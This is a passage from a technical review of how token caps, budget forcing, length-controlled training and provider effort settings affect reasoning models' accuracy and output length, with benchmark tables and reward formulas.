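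This is true by arithmetic for any set of runs, and it is useful because an operator can estimate the quantities from a small trial. In 20 trials of 50 GSM8K problems each, the predicted accuracies were off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. The error was larger on MATH-500, where predictions of accuracy at 2,048 tokens based on results at 1,024 were off by about 12 points, because α_t roughly doubled between the two.

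The token cap at which thinking starts to help rises with the difficulty of the problems. Thinking began to outscore direct answering at a cap between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on a group of five logic and language tasks, and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. Nie and colleagues also argue that this cap rises with model size. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K by 36.2 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 77.1. But these models belong to different generations, and scores differed little by size within each one. Qwen3.5-9B lost 77.7 points, about as many as the 27B model, and Qwen3-32B scored 60.0% with thinking on a smaller sample, close to Qwen3-8B's 56.9%. The newer generation seems to write longer reasoning at either size. Twist and colleagues found the opposite effect of size within the Qwen3 family, where larger models ran out of tokens less often.

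Nie and colleagues tested whether the loss would disappear if the answer had its own space. They gave Qwen3-8B a budget of 512 tokens on GSM8K, limiting the thinking to the first 256 and keeping the rest for the answer. Accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 87.0% when the model answered directly within 256 tokens. They conclude that such short reasoning is too poor to help, even when the answer is sure to fit.

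The result is uncertain because the reservation may not have taken effect. An ordinary run with a 512-token cap and no reserved space produced the same accuracy, the same average length (460 tokens) and the same share of responses that hit the cap (62.6%). Over 98% of the model's thinking runs exceed 256 tokens, so a forced stop at that point should have changed at least the lengths.

In another version, the researchers cut the thinking at 256 tokens and passed it to the same model with thinking switched off, which could use up to 256 more tokens to answer. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, still well below direct answering, but the average total was only 263 tokens. If that figure includes both stages, the model typically stated a result in about eight tokens, whereas direct answering used 147 tokens and could work through the problem.

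Another experiment gives better evidence that leaving room for the answer matters. Nie and colleagues took 106 MATH-500 problems that the model had not finished within 512 tokens in its direct mode, and cut off its thinking at 1,024 tokens. When they scored the unfinished text, 11 problems (10.4%) were correct. When they passed the partial reasoning to a separate answering stage, 38 (35.8%) were correct. The cut-off reasoning was clearly useful here, as long as the model could still use it to write an answer.

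*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports results in the same direction. On one task, Qwen3-14B ran out of tokens on every question when it was limited to 512 in total. Ending the thinking at 512 tokens and allowing 1,500 more for the answer lowered the share of questions on which it ran out by 97 percentage points. The second setup also allowed about four times as many tokens, so the study does not credit the improvement to the forced stop alone.

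The same distinction applies to the losses that Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, found in two of Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers generated new problems in 14 basic operations, such as sorting, division and finding an average. When they capped the output at 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.23% to 53.48% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 69.54% to 44.33%.

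Phi-4-reasoning averaged about 6,066 tokens per problem without the cap and about 1,014 with it, so most responses must have reached the cap or come very close. Much of the drop in score is therefore probably due to responses being cut off before the model could answer. Plain Phi-4, which lacks the extra reasoning training, scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens, so the problems do not need long reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues take the drop as a sign that reasoning models cannot adjust their effort to an easy task. The drop shows that Phi-4-reasoning did not shorten its output to fit the cap, but it is a poor estimate of how the model would do if software ended its thinking early and let it answer.

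### Limits that raise accuracy

Some models do better with a limit because they would otherwise never stop. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that on some prompts, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning until they had filled all the available space. Mellum2's developers limited every thinking model they evaluated to 32,000 thinking tokens so that these runs wouldn't dominate the averages. They note that larger models in the same families stop much more reliably.

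Twist and colleagues counted a run as an overflow if it used all 32,000 tokens without leaving the thinking section, and as a loop if it ended in a repeated passage of at least 2,000 characters with three or more full repetitions. Loops appeared in 94% of the overflows. Ending the thinking early turned some of these failures into correct programs. CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 percentage points on average under its best limit, and Llama-R1-8B's token use per correct answer fell from roughly 300,000 to 61,000.

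*ThinkBit* isolates the effect especially well because it compares versions of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same problems. Two of these versions, Q2_K and UD-IQ2_M, are heavily compressed, which means their numerical weights are stored less precisely to save memory.

| Version | Forced answer at 1,000 | At 4,000 | At 16,000 | No forced answer, 32,000 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
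| Q2_K | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| UD-IQ2_M | 28.2% | 27.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

A limit of 1,000 tokens lowers the uncompressed model's score by 16 points and raises the compressed Q2_K version's score by almost 14. The compressed versions often fail to finish, so forcing an answer earns points on runs that would otherwise have scored nothing. Letting them think longer before the forced stop brings no clear benefit.

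The two effects can be written as a balance. Let s be the share of runs that would have finished by themselves after the limit, and d the drop in their accuracy when the limit cuts them short. Let u be the share that would never have finished, and g the accuracy of the answers the software forces from them. If unfinished runs otherwise score zero, then:

change in accuracy = u × g − s × d

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a limit on thinking cuts off 40 runs. Thirty of them would have finished late, and cutting them off lowers their accuracy from 90% to 50%, a loss of 12 correct answers. The other 10 would never have finished, and 40% of their forced answers are right, a gain of 4. Overall, the limit reduces the number of correct answers by 8. If 10 of the runs would have finished late and 30 would never have finished, the same limit would increase it by 8.

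Harder problems have more useful long runs to lose to a limit, but in the code study they also produced more overflows, so difficulty alone does not predict whether a limit will help. Keeping space for the answer raises g, but a cap on total output loses most of that gain.

Gains were smaller for NVIDIA's models for images and video. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) compares runs with thinking limits of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens, plus a 500-token grace period, to runs limited only to 16,384 tokens in total. A thinking limit raised accuracy on several tasks. The developers suggest that it ended loops on unfamiliar kinds of task and trimmed excessive reasoning on simple ones. On some of these benchmarks, the model did better without thinking at all. For example, it scored 85.4% without thinking and 76.1% with it on questions about text in photographs.

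*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) repeats the comparison with a single limit of 13,000 tokens and a grace period of 1,024. The limit raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on a set of visual mathematics problems and from 67.5% to 70.3% on questions about videos. The runs without a thinking limit still had a maximum length of 16,384 tokens, so some may have ended without an answer. The gain over unlimited thinking could be smaller, although more tokens would not help a model caught in a loop.

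Twist and colleagues chose each model's best limit after seeing its scores, and they describe the results as an upper bound on what an operator could achieve. An operator who has to choose the limit in advance will usually see a smaller gain.

More thinking also helps less when the answer depends on a fact the model either knows or does not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that accuracy on such questions fluctuated as forced budgets grew for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-14B. Very tight budgets still lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6% on short factual questions when their thinking budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budgets often left the reasoning incomplete.

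A fixed limit is a crude way to catch loops because it also cuts off productive runs. In the code study, 99% of the runs that produced an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of thinking contained no detected loop, and a 16,000-token limit would have cut them all short. Software that checked for repetition could let most of those runs continue, though it would miss loops that repeat an idea in new words.

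Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried a gentler method on small models, which was to raise the probability of the token that ends the response. At the ends of repeated blocks, that token was already among the five most likely next tokens in 87.5% of cases, so the model was often close to stopping. The method shortened responses by up to half without lowering accuracy and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than budget forcing, but it does not guarantee a maximum length.

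## Experiments that train a model to a budget

A forced stop cuts off a model's reasoning even if it is unfinished. Length-controlled training is meant to make forced stops unnecessary by rewarding the model for finishing at the length the prompt requests. It also tests whether models miss stated budgets mainly because they weren't trained to meet them.

### L1's reward for an exact length

Aggarwal and Welleck began with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that had already been trained to reason through mathematics problems. They added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, choosing n at random between 100 and 4,000.

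They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and compares every answer with the average of its group. The score was:

reward = C − α × |n − L|

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens the model generated, and α controls how large the penalty is for missing the target. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003.

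| Answer | Tokens away from the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 400 | 0.88 |
| Correct | 3,333 | about 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.12 |

A correct answer that misses the target length by more than about 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Misses that large are rare because the requested and actual lengths both stay below about 4,000 tokens in training. But the penalty also matters for much smaller misses. Running 1,000 tokens past the target lowers the reward by 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 30 percentage points.

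The formula also rewards stopping on problems the model cannot solve. If every answer in a group is wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and the answer closest to the target length scores highest. The length penalty also makes the model pad its reasoning on easy problems. If the prompt requests 3,000 tokens, the model has to use 3,000 even on a problem that needs 300.

### A maximum that is soft by design

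To get a model that treats the number as a ceiling, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the exact-length version for another 120 steps with a different reward:

reward = C × clip(α × (n − L) + δ, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.5. Assuming α is still 0.0003, a correct answer at the limit gets a reward of 0.5. One that finishes 400 tokens early gets 0.62, and one that runs 400 tokens over gets 0.38. The reward reaches zero only at about 1,667 tokens over the limit.

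A wrong answer earns no reward at any length, so a correct answer slightly over the limit always scores higher. Aggarwal and Welleck made the reward decline gradually because a sudden cut-off would give the training algorithm no gradient to follow. The trained model tends to stay below the limit but is not guaranteed to.

Because all wrong answers score the same, this formula alone doesn't reward the model for stopping early on a problem it can't solve. The maximum-length version may have kept the habit of not stopping early from its earlier training, and it still received some exact-length requests.

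### How closely L1 keeps to the request

Aggarwal and Welleck tested the exact-length version with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Its signed mean error was about 3% on mathematics and between 20% and 40% on unfamiliar tasks. In the paper's plots, the lengths for each request usually cluster near the target, with some above and some below it. The root-mean-square error on mathematics was 18%, or roughly 380 tokens on a request for 2,048.

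The difference between the two measures matters most in a follow-up experiment, where the researchers trained the same model for 500 more steps.

| Type of problem | Mean error, before and after | Root-mean-square error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% → 3.2% | 18.4% → 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% → 10.9% | 31.4% → 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% → 23.6% | 42.6% → 33.5% |

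In mathematics, the extra training nearly halved the typical distance between the model's reasoning length and its budget, although the mean showed no improvement. Accuracy fell slightly at the largest budgets, probably because the model became less likely to exceed its budget on hard problems.

On general knowledge questions, the model missed the requested length by the most when that length was longest. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning helps little on such questions. If so, the model presumably stopped once it had an answer, which was sensible even though it didn't keep to the budget.

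### Accuracy compared with forced stopping

Aggarwal and Welleck also applied budget forcing to the original DeepScaleR model. With budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the budget-forced model, which more than doubled its accuracy. The forced stop often cut off the original model before it finished its argument, whereas L1 had learned to complete an argument within the budget. The gap narrows as the budget grows because the budget-forced model's accuracy rises faster with length than L1's.

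One of the paper's examples shows how a short budget can lead to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, L1 chose the right method and reduced the problem to the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. It then gave the sum as 391,600 instead of 291,600 and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and gave the correct answer, 540. This fits a broader pattern in L1's outputs, where words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

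L1 performs well on short budgets. On four sets of mathematics problems, its maximum-length version averaged 47.8% accuracy with 816 tokens per answer. GPT-4o, a far larger model without reasoning training, averaged 45.6% with 840 tokens.

At the other end of the range, L1 lost accuracy. DeepScaleR originally scored 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and the maximum-length version of L1 scored 27.3%. Length control caused only part of this drop. When Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR within the same 4,000-token space but without any length instruction, it scored 32.1%, so about 8 of the 13 points were lost because the training left no room for long reasoning. This split is uncertain, because the corresponding share on the 2025 exam was only 2 of 6 points and each exam has just 30 problems. Later work on larger models, described below, found the same kind of loss.

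### Reminders during the reasoning

L1 receives its budget once, at the start, while *BudgetThinker* adds reminders during generation. Its software divides the budget into eighths and inserts a special token at each division, so the model can see in its own text that, for example, three-eighths of the budget remain. The same eight special tokens work for any budget, whereas a reminder every 50 tokens would require 200 different special tokens for a budget of 10,000 tokens.

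Training has two stages. The model first imitates 41,000 worked solutions that already contain the reminders. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part is:

length reward = max(1 − γ × ((B − L)/B)², 0)

B is the budget, and γ is 1 for an answer within the budget and 16 for one over it. An answer that uses half the budget gets 75% of the length reward, and one that runs 25% over gets none. Correctness still counts for more than length, since a correct, properly formatted answer that runs far over budget earns 0.85 and a wrong one of ideal length earns 0.30. Under L1's exact-length formula, a correct answer that ran far enough over budget could score lower than a wrong one of ideal length.

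The researchers trained with a budget of 6,000 tokens, lowered it in steps to 2,000 and finished with a mixture of all the budgets. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

| Stage of training | Finished within 2,000 tokens | Accuracy at 2,000 | Finished within 10,000 tokens | Accuracy at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
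| Lowered in steps to 2,000 | 86.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| After the final mixture | 79.8% | 81.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

Even the finished model exceeded a 2,000-token budget on one problem in five. In these tests, the software cut off the thinking at the budget and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so the accuracy figures reflect both the training and this hard limit. The method made almost no difference on the harder 2024 AIME, where the model scored 28.9% with 10,000 tokens both before and after the training.

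*BudgetThinker* also helps separate the effect of the reminders from that of the training. A version trained without reminders was less accurate, and the gap between its actual length and the budget closed more slowly during training. Reminders every 50 tokens worked worse than reminders every 250, and spacing them an eighth of the budget apart worked best. A visible count therefore seems to help, as long as the reminders are not too frequent.

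Training can make forced stops less damaging even when the prompt contains no budget. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate 525 long solutions. When they limited it to one 256-token step of thinking, about 75% of its responses ran out of space. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 school mathematics problems, rewarding shorter correct answers more and penalising unfinished ones. Under budget forcing, the new version averaged 9.2 percentage points higher on GSM8K and used 41.8% fewer tokens.

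### Learning from examples of different lengths

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate many answers to each problem. Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, used only imitation. For each mathematics problem, they prepared several correct solutions, from detailed to extremely brief. They paired each solution with a request that stated its length, such as "Please answer using approximately 150 tokens for the reasoning", and trained the model to reproduce the solution.

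To make the shortest solutions, Fan and colleagues used an automatic tool that deletes unimportant words. It tended to delete numbers and operators, so they retrained it on examples from GPT-4. They also trained a model to write the shortened reasoning as fluent sentences. Leaving out either step lowered accuracy.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally scored 71.2% on MATH-500 with an average of 575 reasoning tokens. After the training it scored 68.8% with 429 tokens and 58.0% with 226. TokenSkip, an earlier method that also trains on shortened reasoning, scored 50.4% with 326.

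Length labels had failed when Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B on them. One likely reason is that s1-32B was trained on only one solution per problem, so it could learn a suitable length from the problem and ignore the label. In *CtrlCoT*, the same problem appears with several solutions, and only the label indicates which one to produce. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the amount of data and the length of the reasoning. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models, especially the weaker ones, still deviate from the requested length. The models' reasoning also runs to hundreds of tokens, so the results provide little evidence about budgets in the thousands.

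### Effort relative to the question

A fixed number of tokens can be more than enough for one question and far too few for another, so Kleinman and colleagues trained their e1 models with budgets expressed as percentages, using instructions such as "Let's spend 50% effort."

For each problem and effort level, the model generates 16 answers. The length limit is the average length of the correct ones, multiplied by 2.5 and by the requested percentage. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if it is shorter than the limit and 0 otherwise. If the correct answers average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 1,000 tokens at 20% effort, 2,000 at 40% and 5,000 at 100%. A harder problem with longer correct answers gets a higher limit. The limits shrink as the answers become shorter during training.

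At the start of training, the requested effort level had no effect on length, but by the end both length and accuracy rose with it. Across models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning on mathematics was about a third as long as before, with equal or better accuracy. At 1.5 billion parameters, e1 was more accurate than the exact-length version of L1 for the same number of tokens, and it slightly outperformed the maximum-length version at effort levels above 60%. At full effort, e1 spent about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

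Setting effort to 50% does not automatically produce half the tokens, so Kleinman and colleagues used 45 problems to work out which setting produces which share of the full-effort length. On other mathematics problems, the average error after this adjustment was about 11%. Their formula keeps the sign of the difference between the actual and desired shares, so positive and negative errors can cancel and the average may understate individual misses, as with L1's formula.

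A percentage suits a user who is willing to trade some quality for shorter reasoning. It does not work as a token limit, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens 50% effort will take on a new question. The model also learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are wrong, because every wrong answer earns zero reward, whatever its length.

### How models learn low, medium and high effort

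Named effort levels, such as "low", are now standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). The basic method for training a reasoning model, which DeepSeek published with its R1 model, scores only the final answer and its format. Because this reward doesn't penalize long reasoning, it doesn't train a model to think less when the prompt says "low".

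Effort training teaches a model to match its reasoning length to an effort label by treating length differently for each label. DeepSeek did this by varying the length penalties described earlier with the effort level. Kleinman and colleagues describe another recipe, ThinkDial, which uses a separate system prompt for each level and several stages of training.

With training methods like these, the model can learn what a label means from the reward attached to it, and the label's wording may matter little. Kleinman and colleagues tested this by replacing the effort percentage with the number of points, from 1 to 5, that a correct answer would supposedly earn. They loosened the length limit as the points rose, and the model learned to think longer when offered more points.

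They then replaced the limit with a penalty per token that fell as the points rose. With a base penalty of 0.0001, the reasoning became shorter overall, but the points had no effect on its length. With a base penalty of 0.001, the length varied with the points, but it fell below 2,000 tokens on every set of problems. Developers who train effort levels this way may therefore have to tune the penalty carefully to get levels that are both distinct and useful.

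### Training only the decision to stop

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted their 14-billion-parameter model to stop thinking at 30,000 tokens and answer. The model, built on Qwen3, had been filling its entire 40,960-token context on 60% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

Teknium and colleagues let the model reason, inserted the end-of-thinking marker at 30,000 tokens and used the result as training data. The model learned only from the marker that closes the thinking and the one that ends the response. The researchers wanted to avoid training the model on its own long and often repetitive reasoning, and to leave its way of reasoning unchanged.

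| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Still thinking at 40,960 before | Still thinking at 40,960 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 55.4% | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7% | 46.8% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4% | 60.2% | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 42.5% | 60.0% | 0.1% |

These results show that a small amount of training can nearly eliminate runs that never end. Teknium and colleagues say that the model essentially learns to count to a fixed number and stop, but the results do not show how close to the target it stops, because a run that stopped anywhere in the 10,960 tokens after the target would still pass.

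An earlier trial with a limit of 20,000 tokens went less well. Training on the marker alone again removed almost all the overlong runs, but AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 55.0% to 35.4%. Training on the full text of the same examples raised the share of overlong runs on GPQA Diamond from 18.2% to 49.6%, perhaps because the model learned to imitate long-running reasoning.

The trial also casts doubt on whether the stopping data caused the large gain in programming. As a control, Teknium and colleagues gave the model the same amount of extra training without any shortened examples. Its LiveCodeBench score rose to 46.0%, higher than with either kind of stopping data. They suspect that the second stage of training happened to correct a fault in the first. Much of the improvement at 30,000 tokens may also come from that correction.

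### When a training limit becomes a habit

In all these experiments, the researchers meant to change how long the model reasons. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget Internalization* that ordinary reasoning training can do this by accident. Reinforcement learning on long answers is expensive, so developers usually cap the length of each answer during training. An answer that reaches the cap before it is complete gets no reward.

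Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems with caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested the trained models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The largest test budget was 64,000 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B and 16,000 for the other two. The prompts did not mention any budget.

| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the cap, before and after | Accuracy at the largest budget, before and after | Average length at the largest budget, before and after |
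|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.2% | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1,000 | 0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,100 → 2,000 |

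In all 18 runs, the trained models did much better than the originals near the training cap and much worse when both had far larger budgets. Qwen3.5-4B trained with the 8,000-token cap gained no accuracy when its budget rose from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the original model's accuracy doubled. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. A developer who tested only at the training cap would see a large improvement and miss the loss at larger budgets.

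Training on a varied set of puzzles instead of mathematics gave similar results. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B gained only 0.6 percentage points at its 2,000-token cap but lost 10.6 points at 16,000 tokens.

Part of the trained model's gain near the cap comes from finishing its answers. At 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B almost never completed an AIME answer. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the 67.2% of the model trained with a 4,000-token cap. On AIME, forcing an answer raised the score only to 9.4%, compared with 35.9% for the trained model. Training therefore taught the model to solve hard mathematics in fewer tokens. For the science questions, a forced stop would have given an operator most of the benefit while preserving the model's ability to use larger budgets.

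To test whether the trained model was merely stopping too early, the researchers made it continue up to four times by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens did not change. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself. The test provides limited evidence for this because it added only about 2,600 tokens to an average of 5,000, leaving the total far short of the original model's 27,300. Prolonging thinking this way also gives uneven results in models without such training.

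Stating a budget in the prompt did not restore control either. The original Qwen3.5-4B averaged 23,400 tokens whether the stated budget was 4,000 or 16,000. A version trained with a stated budget of 4,000 tokens and a matching cap shortened its reasoning from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 when the prompt included that budget. But its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%, and it left more than a third of the budget unused.

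The effect can be useful on tasks where the original model uses more tokens than it needs. With a large budget, Qwen3.5-4B with the 8,000-token cap scored 76.1% on the science questions using 4,560 tokens, compared with 78.3% using 11,150 tokens for the original. On LiveCodeBench, its score fell by one percentage point and its average length fell from about 38,300 tokens to 8,300.

### Attempts to avoid the loss

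Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to keep the gain and avoid the loss by changing one part of the training at a time. These tests used Qwen3.5-4B, mostly with the 8,000-token cap, and 16 answers per AIME problem. Each variant had only one training run, and many margins of error are around 10 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
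| Standard, with the 8,000-token cap | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Ignore unfinished answers | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Force an answer at the cap | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Remove a known bias towards short correct answers | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak pull towards the original model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
| Strong pull towards the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
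| Imitate solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitate solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The results seem to depend more on the training data than on the details of the algorithm. On the standard mathematics problems, 79% of the original model's answers exceeded the 8,000-token cap. Almost all long reasoning therefore scored zero, and the rewards went mostly to short reasoning that succeeded. On the easier problems, only 24% of answers exceeded the cap, and the model kept most of its ability at 64,000 tokens.

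Ignoring unfinished answers removes the punishment for long reasoning, but the bias towards short answers remains because only they can earn a reward. Forcing an answer at the cap allows long reasoning to be rewarded too. This almost eliminated the loss, but the model gained nothing at 8,000 tokens. That is unsurprising, because the software supplied the ending in training, so the model didn't need to learn to write one. The tests did not force an answer, so they may understate how well this version would do when an operator uses forced stops.

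The two imitation experiments show that the problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Both trained the model on correct solutions of at most about 4,000 tokens, but in one the reasoning had ended naturally and in the other it had been cut off. Training on the finished reasoning preserved the model's ability to think for longer, while training on the cut-off reasoning damaged it more than any other variant did. Teknium and colleagues' trial at 20,000 tokens fits this pattern, since it also trained a model to stop partway through its reasoning, and the model lost about 20 points on AIME.

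No variant kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the original accuracy at 64,000. All three models are small, with no more than about five billion active parameters, and developers of larger models may use caps high enough to avoid the problem. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several caps, or telling the model how many tokens it has, so that it learns to treat a short budget as one condition among many. L1's training already varied the target length, but every target was below 4,000 tokens, so it offers no evidence on whether the remedy would preserve reasoning that needs tens of thousands.

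## Effort settings in released models: documentation and measurements

Users of a commercial model cannot retrain it and often cannot see its reasoning. As of late 2026, their main control over how much it reasons is the effort setting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document what their settings do, and outside researchers have tested parts of that documentation.

### What the providers promise

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, though less than at higher levels, and it can skip thinking on simple ones. Anthropic says the setting affects every token in a response, including tool calls and the visible answer, but that it barely changes the length of replies on Claude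 Fable 5.2.

OpenAI has seven effort levels, from none to max, and each model supports only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for "none". OpenAI says that, within a level, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some models also have a separate "pro" mode that does more work at any given effort level, so the level alone does not determine how much computation a request uses.

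Google's *Thinking* describes up to four thinking levels, from minimal to high, for Gemini 3 and later models. The minimal level comes as close as possible to no thinking, and users cannot turn thinking off completely in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of the three providers specifies a number of tokens for any effort level. The firm limit that Anthropic and OpenAI offer is a cap on total output, including both the thinking and the answer. OpenAI warns that a response can reach this cap before it contains any visible text, and that the user still pays for the thinking. The same problem left Qwen3-8B with no room for an answer in Verma's test. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

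Recent models can still use up their output limit on thinking before they finish answering. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models from three providers in a guessing game. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking on a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before it completed the visible answer. Raising the limit did not help, because the model thought for longer and used up the higher limit too. The researchers ran it at medium effort instead, and it beat both of the other models at high effort.

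### From numbers to levels

Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a numerical thinking budget, which can range from 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google calls this a soft limit and warns that the total number of thinking tokens may vary, so the budget doesn't guarantee a maximum. From Gemini 3 on, Google uses levels instead, which it says simplify the choice. A request that sets both a level and a budget returns an error. The change seems incomplete, because Google's sample code still sends a budget of 1,024 tokens to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

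Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains the change more fully. Claude now decides on each request whether to think and how much, which Anthropic says suits workloads that mix easy and hard requests, and long tasks where the right amount of reasoning changes from step to step. Anthropic calls numerical thinking budgets a legacy feature, and describes using one together with an effort level only for Claude Opus 4.5.

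Kleinman and colleagues made much the same argument for their percentage settings. Poor adherence to numerical budgets may have been another reason for the change, but neither *Thinking* nor *Steering thinking* mentions it.

Users lost three things in exchange, the first being a number to check the model against. The relative error used earlier, (n − B)/B, can't be calculated for a setting like "medium" because there is no budget B. Outsiders can still test whether a higher level produces more thinking, but not whether a given run went over budget.

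An effort level, unlike a token budget, means different things on different models. Anthropic says that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and it advises users to retest the levels when they upgrade. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas earlier Opus models default to high. Differences between providers are larger still. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gave several models the same language tasks at different effort levels. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 thinking tokens per trial at max effort, and GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh.

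Finally, users lose the ability to limit thinking while leaving room for the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its numerical ceiling in Kraishan's experiment. On models that offer only effort levels and a cap on total output, a user who needs a firm ceiling has to cap the thinking and the answer together and risk losing the answer.

### Whether thinking follows the level

Most evidence indicates that models think more at higher effort levels. In the study of language tasks, average thinking never decreased as a model's effort level rose. *CaveBench* (2026) measured the effect for two recent models on 200 questions whose answers are sequences of six physical events.

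| Model | Effort | Average thinking tokens | Sequences fully correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol used about seven times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low. Gemini 3.8 Flash tripled its thinking between low and medium but added only 9% between medium and high, and its accuracy fell sharply. Its effort levels were less evenly spaced than their names suggest.

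Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found much weaker effects in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They ran both models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem: arithmetic written in digits, arithmetic written in words, syllogisms, checks of logical consistency, reasoning about relations, and intuitive judgements about causes. They mainly wanted to know whether problems that take people longer also take a model more tokens. Across the six tasks, the correlation between human time and token count was about 0.89 at every effort level.

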